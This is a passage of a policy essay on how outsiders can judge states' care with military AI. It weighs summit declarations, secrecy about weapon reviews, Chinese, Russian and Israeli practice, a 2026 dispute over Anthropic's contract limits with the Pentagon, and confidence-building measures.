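| Summit | Statement | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
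| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The last figure comes from the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that only 35 of the 85 states attending had signed when the summit closed. Ten more states endorsed the statement later, so anyone who drew conclusions from the first list would have misjudged them.

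A country may also be missing from a list of endorsers for diplomatic reasons. Israel attended the summit in The Hague but did not endorse its statement. The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia, so its absence from the list does not show whether it would have endorsed the statement. When the United States refused to endorse the 2026 declaration, it had already published a directive and endorsed both earlier statements. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes some countries' hesitation to tensions between the United States and its European allies.

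A refusal is even weaker evidence when it concerns nuclear weapons. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Some of these states have publicly promised to keep people in control.

### What armed forces normally keep secret

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires parties to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances, but not to publish the answer. China and Russia are parties, so they must review AI weapons, but outsiders can't expect to see the reviews. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, though the American directive requires a legal review of weapons that need senior approval under it. Britain has published a description of how it conducts reviews, but not its reviews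 of individual weapons.

Armed forces have good reasons to keep their rules of engagement and test results secret. Rules of engagement state when troops may use force, and an enemy who knew them could stay just below that threshold. Test results could reveal which decoys work against a weapon or what weather stops its sensors from working. A careful force has more test results to protect than a careless one, so it has at least as much reason for secrecy.

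The table gives rough guesses of how often careful and careless armed forces would be silent. The figures for test results are the same as those given earlier. The last column starts from even odds that a force is careful or careless.

| What an observer can't find | Careful forces silent | Careless forces silent | Likelihood ratio | Chance that precautions are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general policy on AI weapons | 60% | 80% | 1.3 | 57% |
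| The legal review of a particular weapon | 95% | 98% | 1.03 | 51% |
| Test results | 90% | 98% | 1.09 | 52% |
| A policy that the state used to publish and has not replaced | 5% | 25% | 5 | 83% |

The first three rows would barely change most decisions. The last row is different because the state has already shown that it can publish such a policy without unacceptable harm. Similarly, general military secrecy doesn't fully explain why a state would publish rules for one kind of weapon but not for a comparable one, such as how it approves armed drones but not how it approves autonomous ones.

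In June 2026, the White House withdrew the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, along with its "associated guidance". The guidance presumably includes a public list of forbidden uses, such as removing people from critical steps in presidential decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and orders a classified annex. The annex may contain the old prohibitions, but foreign governments can't check whether it does.

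Informed readers disagree about how much changed. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) gives one view in its title. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision of the weapons directive, finds more continuity than change, but adds that people may not trust this administration to carry out what it wrote. The government replaced part of what it withdrew, so a ratio of 5 would be too high here, but outsiders still have more reason for concern than if no list had ever existed.

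### China, Russia and Israel

All three states have told outsiders something about military AI, so none is completely silent.

| State | What it has published or said abroad | What it reportedly does |
|---|---|---|
| China | Position papers for UN talks; support for the 2023 summit statement | State media have shown drone swarms and armed robot dogs |
| Russia | A defence ministry concept for weapons that use AI; opposition to a new treaty | Ukrainian military intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that can find and choose its own targets |
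| Israel | Statements at UN talks about human judgement; military statements about its intelligence tools | Intelligence officers have described AI systems that suggest people and buildings to attack |

China's position is less restrictive than it sounds because of how it defines the weapons it objects to. In a 2018 paper, China listed five features of these weapons: they are lethal, they operate without human intervention, nobody can stop them after launch, they kill indiscriminately, and they can evolve beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five, hardly any commander would want one. China could keep a promise to avoid such weapons while fielding drones that choose their own targets, as long as someone could call them back.

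The problem extends beyond China. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. Two governments could own the same model of drone and both truthfully deny having such weapons.

Russia's published concept has not ruled out rapid development of autonomous weapons. Ukraine has a motive to make Russia look reckless in its account of the V2U drone, but it can also examine the wreckage. A captured drone may show that it carries a computer able to recognise targets, but it is less likely to show whether the operator was supposed to approve each attack, since that may depend on settings and orders.

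The most detailed claims about Israeli practice came from insiders. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing interviews with intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The military replied that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine targets independently. If Israel had published a rule requiring human approval, that alone would not have settled whether 20 seconds was enough.

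How much the three publish is therefore a poor guide to how carefully they use AI. China's papers show what it is willing to condemn, but they reveal little about how its army authorises an attack. Outsiders know far more about particular Israeli systems than about Israel's rules for using them.

### What Anthropic's limits revealed

A company that supplies an armed force can sometimes reveal that force's practices. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two terms of its Pentagon contract that barred the use of its model Claude in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, the Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes", labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers.

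The dispute was good evidence that Anthropic took the two limits seriously, since it risked losing a major customer to keep them. But the limits were narrow. NOTUS notes that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. A ban on autonomous weapons would allow those attacks if people approved them. An outsider who knew only about the ban might have assumed that Claude played no part in choosing targets.

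What the dispute revealed about the Pentagon is less clear. The Pentagon might have planned to put Claude in autonomous weapons, or it might have objected to any supplier having a veto over its operations. Suppose there was initially a 30% chance that it had such plans, and that a department with them would reject the limits 95% of the time, while one without them would do so 70% of the time. The rejection would then raise the chance of such plans to only about 37%.

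The June memorandum suggests that control was at least part of the reason. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or significantly change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Freedberg's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) links the memorandum to Anthropic in its headline.

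The dispute did not reveal what the replacement suppliers had agreed to. A company's public usage policy may differ from its military contract, which outsiders seldom see. The memorandum also gives suppliers a reason not to ask for limits, or to keep quiet about any they negotiate, so a supplier's silence about military use is weaker evidence that it has no limits than it was before the dispute.

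### The cost of guessing wrong

A government that wrongly assumes another army is careful may not prepare for accidents. Allies can make this mistake as easily as rivals. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon whether it had briefed allies about American autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. He warned that hasty changes to the directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. An adversary might provoke such an incident to persuade an ally to close its bases to American forces.

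The opposite mistake is to assume that a rival is reckless and cut one's own safeguards to keep up. The White House asserts in its memorandum that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The public text offers no evidence for this, though the government may have secret evidence. The memorandum also orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A rival could read that order as proof that America was cutting its safeguards, and respond by cutting its own.

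In a simple game, a little evidence can be enough to start this. Each number is the payoff to a force choosing whether to keep its safeguards.

| | Rival keeps its safeguards | Rival cuts its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Keep safeguards | 4 | 1 |
| Cut safeguards | 3 | 2 |

If the force thinks its rival is equally likely to keep or cut safeguards, keeping and cutting its own are each worth 2.5. Suppose the rival's silence about testing lowers the chance that it is careful from 50% to 48%, as in the third row of the earlier table. Keeping safeguards is now worth 2.44 and cutting them 2.48, so even this weak evidence is enough to make the force cut them. If the rival reasons in the same way, both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

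But untested weapons also endanger the side that uses them. If this danger lowers both payoffs for cutting safeguards by 1, they become 2 and 1, and the force does at least as well by keeping its safeguards whatever the rival does. Horowitz made a similar point when he told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. The argument is strongest for faults that would hurt the force's own troops or make its weapons miss, and weaker for faults that would kill foreign civilians, whose deaths may do the force much less harm.

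Delegates and officials often describe military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, a harsher game in which each side does better by cutting safeguards, whatever its rival does. Changing the 3 in the table to a 5 produces this game. In a one-time decision, even perfect knowledge of the rival's practice would then not change what either side chose, so transparency would help only if it came with penalties or if the two sides expected to deal with each other again.

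### Declarations about military AI

Confidence-building measures are steps states take to reduce fear and misunderstanding, often without a binding treaty. For military AI, states could exchange national policies, describe how they review weapons, or warn each other about accidents. In 2021 Horowitz and Paul Scharre, another former Pentagon official, proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. They modelled it on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their warships.

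The measures have made little progress. A global commission attached to the REAIM summits recommended a permanent dialogue and a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, but RSIS found neither in the 2026 statement. CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* asks whether middle powers will advance such measures if the great powers become more aloof. Middle powers can develop common forms and definitions, but they can't supply information about Chinese or American weapons.

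Verification is very difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update might let a drone attack without its operator's approval, and the drone would look the same. States could also file false declarations, as the Soviet Union did about biological weapons. And a full description of how a weapon identifies its targets could help an enemy deceive it.

These objections are much weaker against modest measures. A hotline is useful even if neither side believes the other's published policy. Navies could partly verify rules for encounters between uncrewed ships, because each could see whether the other's vessels kept their distance. Publishing the name of the office that approves autonomous weapons would reveal nothing about the weapons' sensors, and foreign officials would know whom to call after an accident.

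States could also report each year how many autonomous weapons they had reviewed and how many they had rejected, without naming any. A government could invent the numbers, so they would be weak evidence at first. They would become more useful if a parliament or an inspector general could check them against secret files. If a state reported zero while visibly fielding such weapons, observers would have reason to ask why. A refusal to report would be more informative once other states had begun to do so. The Pentagon gave a figure of this kind in 2019, when it said that no weapon had yet needed senior review.
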